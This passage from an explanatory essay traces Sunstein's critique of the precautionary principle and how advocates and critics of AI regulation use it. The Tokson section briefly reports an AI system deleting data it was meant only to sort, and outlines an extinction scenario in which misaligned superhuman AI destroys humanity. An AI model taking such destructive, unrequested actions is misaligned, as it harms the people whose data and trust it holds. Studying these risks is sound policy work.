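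In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein was more critical of the maximin rule, calling it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it would probably reduce people's well-being. He still found it attractive in four situations, but in two of them the worst case is so likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating it. Maximin adds something only in the other two, uncertainty and "fat tails".

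A fat-tailed distribution is one in which extreme events are more common than a bell curve would predict. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, explains that fat tails often arise in systems with feedback. If a microphone is already picking up some sound from its loudspeaker, turning the volume down slightly helps a little, but turning it up slightly can produce a shriek. Because extreme events are still rare, the historical record contains few, and statisticians struggle to estimate their probability. A fat tail can therefore leave a regulator close to uncertainty even when the likelihood of ordinary outcomes is well understood. Sunstein describes fat tails as cases where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. That is stronger than the usual meaning, since the worst outcomes in a fat-tailed distribution are typically still the rarest.

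The 2020 article also gave more weight to the benefits that precaution might prevent. Some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit, which Sunstein calls a "miracle" and treats as the opposite of a worst case. Maximin ignores miracles. A year later, Sunstein argued in *Averting Catastrophe* that maximin may still be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is catastrophic.

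The 2024 paper narrows the range of cases that need maximin. Officials may be unable to give an exact probability but still know that it lies between 2 and 30 percent, for example. Sunstein calls this "bounded uncertainty", and he thinks that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare". Sometimes a range for the benefits is enough to decide on a rule. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost.

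He also defends maximin against economists who deny that uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the real odds. He uses the same distinction between inferred and known odds to answer the objection that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Refusing a gamble may be absurdly cautious when the odds are known to be a million to one in your favour, but not necessarily when they are unknown.

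The budget problem from 2003 also applies to maximin, and it is harder for Sunstein to answer. Suppose a society faces ten possible catastrophes of unknown probability and ten lesser dangers, some of which are 90 percent likely. If it follows maximin, it must spend heavily on each possible catastrophe, and after dealing with even one it may have nothing left for a serious harm that is almost certain to happen. He concludes that maximin has little appeal in such circumstances and suggests that a sensible society would insist on a minimum level of protection without always preparing for the worst.

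Sunstein does not offer a general rule for the hardest cases. At the start of the paper, he describes its final paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help, especially from decision theorists". He concludes that some kind of judgement is unavoidable and that decision theory cannot specify it. He thinks strong precautions are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

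This is a notable concession, because Sunstein had argued for twenty years that excessive precautions can kill people. Accepting too many precautions means accepting some of those deaths. His position is still consistent if he thinks the catastrophe would be much worse, but uncertainty makes that comparison difficult.

### Whose losses count?

Mandel and Gathii (2006), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus the Precautionary Principle*, accept that Sunstein's critique has merit but argue that his alternative fails to solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis, of putting deliberative democracy into practice, and of incorporating social values into the response to threats. They recommend rebuilding the precautionary principle so that it survives his objections.

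Sunstein partly anticipated their complaint about cost-benefit analysis, since he accepted that a poor person's willingness to pay may be the wrong measure. But if officials may depart from the figures for the sake of fairness, they need some way to decide when and by how much, and a presumption in favour of the figures doesn't provide one.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pressed the point about fairness when reviewing Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) in the London Review of Books in April 2008. A poor person will not pay $100,000 to avoid a 10 percent chance of dying of cancer, because they don't have $100,000. The willingness-to-pay method therefore values that person's life at less than $1 million. Waldron thought the method "hopelessly flawed" for this reason and regretted that Sunstein gave so little sustained attention to justice.

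Sunstein's answer in the book is that people often pay for regulation themselves. When a government orders carcinogens out of the water supply, water companies pass the cost on to their customers. A poor household may end up worse off if it has to spend more on cleaner water than it thinks the water is worth. This is a reasonable reply about drinking water, but it doesn't help with climate change, where many of the people in danger live far from the people who would pay to reduce emissions. Sunstein suggests that one could treat greenhouse gas emissions as a kind of tort, a wrong for which the emitters owe compensation.

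Waldron also objects to a long chapter defending the US refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on reducing emissions. In it, Sunstein counts only American costs and benefits, although he grants that this may be morally inappropriate. A government using maximin faces a similar choice, because it must first decide whether to avoid the worst outcome for its own citizens or for everyone. If the sea rises by twenty feet, for example, Bangladesh might face a much greater catastrophe than the United States as a whole.

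### When precaution could itself be catastrophic

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how precaution against one catastrophe can cause another. Dick Cheney, the US vice-president, reportedly held that the government should respond to even a 1 percent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaida build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Waldron argues in the London Review of Books that the same reasoning supported the war, which led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths. Cheney's doctrine is not quite the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, because it involves assigning a probability and then ignoring it. But officials using maximin would also go wrong if they considered the worst outcome of leaving Saddam Hussein in power and forgot that of invading.

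If Sunstein is right that people notice only some of the risks, officials listing worst cases are likely to make this mistake. Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, argues that Sunstein's emphasis on cognitive bias creates a problem for the core argument of *Laws of Fear*. Before anyone applies the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, therefore, someone has to look for the worst outcomes of the precaution as thoroughly as for those of the danger.

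Even with a complete list, the paralysis can return. Sunstein acknowledges that maximin has serious problems if eliminating one worst case creates other uncertain risks. Suppose that allowing a technology and banning it could each lead to an equally terrible catastrophe, and nobody can assign a probability to either. The strong precautionary principle would forbid both choices and maximin would permit both, so neither rule would help a regulator decide.

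The problem is narrower than the one Sunstein found in the strong principle, because maximin still works whenever one worst case is clearly less bad. It fails to settle the choice only when the worst cases are equally bad or nobody can compare them. Sunstein gives the example of comparing a catastrophic loss from a pandemic with the loss from enormous spending to control it. His alternative therefore escapes his objection in most ordinary cases, where it uses cost-benefit analysis, and in catastrophic cases where precaution is clearly the safer choice, but not when precaution might be just as catastrophic.

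Farber proposes a rule that also takes the best outcomes into account. His "α-precautionary principle" assigns each option a cost of

α*H*<sub>W</sub> + (1 − α)*H*<sub>B</sub>

where *H*<sub>W</sub> is the harm in the worst case, *H*<sub>B</sub> is the harm in the best case, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how pessimistic the decision-maker is. If α is 1, only the worst case matters and the rule becomes maximin. Where experts have several competing models, the two figures are the expected results under the most pessimistic and the most optimistic one.

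Farber applies this to doing nothing about climate change. If the worst case would cost $1 trillion, the best case would do no harm and α is 0.5, doing nothing costs $500 billion, and society should be willing to spend that much to avoid it. He then tries a much more optimistic α of 0.01, with a worst case of $1,000 trillion and a best case in which warming brings a $1 trillion benefit. The cost is still about $9 trillion, so a large investment remains worthwhile. Farber reaches a different conclusion about nanotechnology because its possible benefits are also enormous. He favours safety research and limits on public exposure but not a halt to development.

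In the illustrative table, an α of 0.5 gives the sensible answer in all three cases. It restricts the technology when precaution is cheap and allows it in the other two. But α plays the same role in the calculation as a probability of disaster, and the values at which the decision changes are the same as the percentages in the last column. Farber calls α a measure of pessimism and thinks elected officials can understand and debate it more easily than a technical model. He suggests that a central office could set standard values so that agencies would be similarly cautious. That makes the judgement easier to see, but someone still has to choose α.

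The formula can also break a tie between two options with equally bad worst cases, by ranking the one with the better best case higher. A regulator using maximin could not choose between them. But with the formula, a choice between two possible catastrophes would depend entirely on which option offers more if everything goes well.

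## How is the critique used for and against precautionary AI regulation?

Both opponents and supporters of AI regulation cite *Laws of Fear*. Opponents use Sunstein's point that precaution destroys benefits, while supporters use his exception for catastrophes.

### Citing Sunstein against regulation

The law professor John McGinnis argues in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) that governments should not yet regulate AI over the risk of human extinction. He thinks the danger is neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators could not tell which lines of research create it. He also argues that a democracy that regulated alone might empower rogue nations, and that an international agreement would be unworkable because nobody could verify that a country had stopped forbidden research. He would instead subsidise AI that poses no such threat, partly because this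 would teach researchers more about the dangers.

McGinnis uses *Laws of Fear* for one step of his argument that the benefits of AI outweigh the danger. As quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), he agrees that the strong precautionary principle neglects the benefits that regulation prevents, and he asks why these should be "discounted more than the risks of harm". Sunstein's argument about forgone benefits shows that the benefits of AI count, but not that they outweigh the danger. For that, McGinnis relies on his own claim that the benefits are certain and the existential risk is disputed.

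He also wants to postpone regulation until regulators know more. Sunstein's option argument supports waiting when a government can still change course later, but it could not do so after AI had caused human extinction. Druzin and his co-authors add that critics who use Sunstein's work this way overlook his Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who campaigns for "permissionless innovation", quotes Sunstein's description of the idea common to all versions of the precautionary principle. He concludes that almost every version treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". Sunstein doesn't draw that conclusion. He accepts the weak version, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

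Thierer's main argument is closer to Aaron Wildavsky's. He believes that engineers learn how products fail through trial and error, so restricting experiments also prevents people from learning how to make the technology safer. He recommends "resiliency", which is similar to the Wildavsky remedy that Sunstein rejected. Thierer accepts the strictest controls for some harms, such as those that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. For most other AI, he prefers lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law, and he wants critics to prove the danger first. Those remedies work after the damage is done, so they cannot protect people from a system that might kill everyone.

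Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation repeating from the printing press to ChatGPT, and cites Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* on lawmakers' tendency to legislate out of fear. He thinks existing tort, contract and criminal law can deal with AI. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas teaching page, repeats Sunstein's suggestion that loss aversion makes precaution attractive.

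But psychology can also explain why people might fear AI too little. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) points out that people tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced, and that voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster fifty years away. One would have to know how dangerous AI is to judge which bias matters more.

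### Citing Sunstein for regulation

Druzin and his co-authors argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. They believe the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, and that the right to life requires states to act on grave but uncertain threats. They use Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* to answer the objection that AI's benefits outweigh a speculative danger. Sunstein favours "a large margin of safety" against catastrophes of unknown probability, and they conclude that his Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence.

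Sunstein's replacement for the strong precautionary principle supports some AI regulation, but less than Druzin and his co-authors want. Sunstein would allow regulators to consider maximin but not legally require them to follow it, and he tells them to ask what they would lose by doing so. Druzin and his co-authors suggest keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harmful effects, including extinction, though they grant that this shift in the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. Nobody fully understands what a general-purpose AI system might do, so their rule could stop every new model, which makes it much closer to the strong precautionary principle than to Sunstein's replacement.

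In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that governments should follow maximin when a technology creates a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and that for AI this means regulating now. He was replying to the computer scientists who write *AI Snake Oil*. They had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restricting anyone's freedom. Tokson answers that governments already act on risks they can only estimate, such as those of pandemics and climate change.

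Later in the article, however, Tokson argues that experts can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the chances of three steps: that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that it fails to share human goals, and that it then drives humanity to extinction. If the chances were, hypothetically, 50, 20 and 10 percent, the risk of extinction would be 1 percent. Each step has partial precedents. For example, computers already beat people at chess, and one AI system deleted data it was supposed to sort quickly.

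This weakens his case for maximin. A regulator who trusts the 1 percent estimate can calculate about 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. That would justify very expensive precautions under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Is the probability unknown?

Many people have estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Tokson's statement that a majority of experts put the risk at 10 percent or more seems to depend on the wording of the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think catastrophe is almost certain. None of these estimates is based on a record of past cases, and the economists John Kay and Mervyn King think it is misleading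 to assign probabilities to such events, including "our subjection to robots".

Phillips-Robins disagrees and rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks. Like Milton Friedman, he argues that people cannot avoid acting on probabilities, so an official who leaves AI unregulated is acting as if the danger were small. He would have US agencies do a cost-benefit analysis and also explain their reasoning in words, because a tiny change in the probability of a huge loss can reverse the result.

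Sunstein's answer to Friedman also applies to AI. An official's decision may imply a probability without giving anyone a good reason to believe it. But people have some relevant evidence about AI risk, so it doesn't clearly fit pure uncertainty either. It looks more like what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, with a very wide range of probabilities. A precaution that imposes little burden may be worthwhile almost anywhere in that range. For a burdensome one, it matters a great deal whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 50 percent.

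### What would restraint cost?

In 2022, Phillips-Robins knew of no public regulatory assessment that tried to estimate the value of regulating misaligned AI. Researchers have since made several attempts to compare AI's benefits with its dangers.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones, an economist at Stanford, then allows for the possibility that the money achieves little. His main calculation rests on four assumptions:

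- There is a single 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone, about ten years from now.
- Even unlimited spending could remove only half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The table shows how the results change when one assumption changes.

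| Assumption | Best annual spending (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did too little to reduce it. If the initial risk is 0.1 percent and the other values stay as in the main calculation, society should spend nothing. The strong precautionary principle has no level of risk below which society should spend nothing. The model's weakest part is the effect of the spending, which nobody has measured.

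Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway, so his spending doesn't forgo its benefits. A ban would. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to count what people now alive would lose without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom, a philosopher, thinks that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

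(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97 percent risk. That figure comes from a simple calculation that treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40, although he notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching. When he allows safety to improve over time, the best plan often includes a delay, usually of less than ten years. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to build the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it so that researchers can study the actual system. In *Full speed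 ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent.

Leaving out future people makes a large difference to this kind of calculation. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse a view based only on existing people, all things considered. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner explain in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that if future welfare counts as much as present welfare, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and no finite gain can make up for extinction. If later benefits count for less, faster growth now might outweigh even certain extinction in the distant future. The result can therefore depend more on ethics than on evidence about AI.

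A pause could also create substitute risks. Bostrom says that research might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Enforcing a pause might require powers that push the world towards totalitarianism. And if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, the end of the pause might bring a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. This last possibility is a problem for maximin, which gives no basis for choosing between pausing and carrying on if both could end in extinction.

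### From disclosure to a ban

The weakest measures are the easiest to defend against Sunstein's critique. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers don't need permission to release a model. This is weak precaution, and Sunstein suggests disclosure as one of the responses when the evidence of danger is still modest. The paralysis argument has little force against the law because publishing information costs relatively little and gives regulators a better idea of the risk.

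An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further than a disclosure law. As Druzin and his co-authors describe it, developers would have had to make sure they could fully shut down a model before training it. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause harms such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to prevent them. This was well short of what Richard Stewart called prohibition, since a developer who took reasonable care could go ahead. Tokson called the bill "a small step in the right direction", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

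Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no time limit, although Bostrom thinks they favour building superintelligence eventually. A ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe would follow the strong precautionary principle, and Sunstein's objection would apply to it in full. If superintelligence could cure fatal diseases, banning it would pose a plausible risk to health, so the same principle would forbid the ban.

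Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the precautionary principle to answer the critique, because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Even Bostrom's simple calculation favours never launching it if the risk is above 97 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and still wants a ban needs a further argument, such as the value of future generations.

### Weak precaution and innovation

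Some opponents of precaution have proposed an "innovation principle" to counter it. Since 2013, European industry groups have promoted a mild version, under which governments should assess how each new rule would affect innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wants policymakers to reject the precautionary principle for AI altogether. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible. A regulator can consider both the harm from allowing something dangerous, which the precautionary principle emphasizes, and the benefits lost by blocking something harmless, which the innovation principle emphasizes.

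Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from unreliable evidence. Suppose an AI product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, allowing a harmful product would cost $1 billion, and blocking a harmless one would cost $50 million. The expected cost is then $100 million for wrongly allowing the product and $45 million for wrongly blocking it. If tests can't distinguish harmful products from harmless ones, the regulator should block it, because blocking has the lower expected cost. If the tests are informative, it may be better to wait and monitor, unless one expected cost is much larger than the other.

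Kaivanto also uses the model to explain polarisation. If people stop trusting the science, the tests are worthless to them, and each group decides according to its own view of the two costs. The strong versions of both principles conflict for another reason. One forbids trading safety for anything else, and the other does the same for innovation.

A "regulatory sandbox", a limited trial that a regulator supervises closely, is one way to gather evidence while waiting. But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes don't suit general-purpose AI models, because these models have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the losses from a wrong decision. They are also the models that people fear might lead to superintelligence. The two principles may be compatible in theory, but the method helps least with the models people disagree about most. The method also bears out Sunstein's prediction that an amended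 precautionary principle would begin to resemble weighing costs against benefits.

### Sunstein's AI commission

Sunstein himself proposes more intervention than readers of McGinnis or Thierer might expect. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, posted on 11 September 2026, he wrote that the United States needs a federal AI regulator "now", because of current risks and growing public concern. He would prefer a commission of about five members, independent of the president, though he doubts the Supreme Court would allow Congress to create one. The regulator could investigate companies, require regular reports from them and impose fines. It might also have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation.

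The commission's rules might "generally" have to take account of costs and benefits. Sunstein would also give it explicit power to issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably with review by the courts. This resembles the division in *Laws of Fear* between cost-benefit analysis for most problems and special treatment for catastrophes, although the post mentions neither maximin nor the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Sunstein leaves open whether companies should need a licence. That question matters most for the burden of proof, because a commission that could only make rules and issue orders would have to justify restricting a model, whereas a licensing system might require the developer to justify releasing it. He calls all these suggestions preliminary and tentative.

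Six days later, in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), Sunstein rejected the argument that the United States should not regulate AI until China does. AI companies can already be liable under American law for wrongs such as fraud and libel, and he thinks it would be hard to argue that this liability should wait for China. He compares the commission to the Federal Trade Commission, which builds on older law but goes beyond it, whereas Dickinson would not go beyond the older law.

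Sunstein also warns that regulation could backfire. Rules meant to stop AI from launching cyberattacks might hold back AI that defends against such attacks, which he says "might be very bad". He therefore supports a commission only if it can be designed to protect against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests.

His argument about China works best for harms that American rules can prevent on their own. Matt Reardon objected in a comment on the post that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to protect people from existential risk. Such rules would restrict the most advanced systems, where falling behind a rival might matter most. If a Chinese company could build a system that endangers everyone, American regulation alone would not remove the danger. Sunstein agrees that an international agreement is immensely important,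 but he doesn't explain how to solve the verification problem that led McGinnis to dismiss one.
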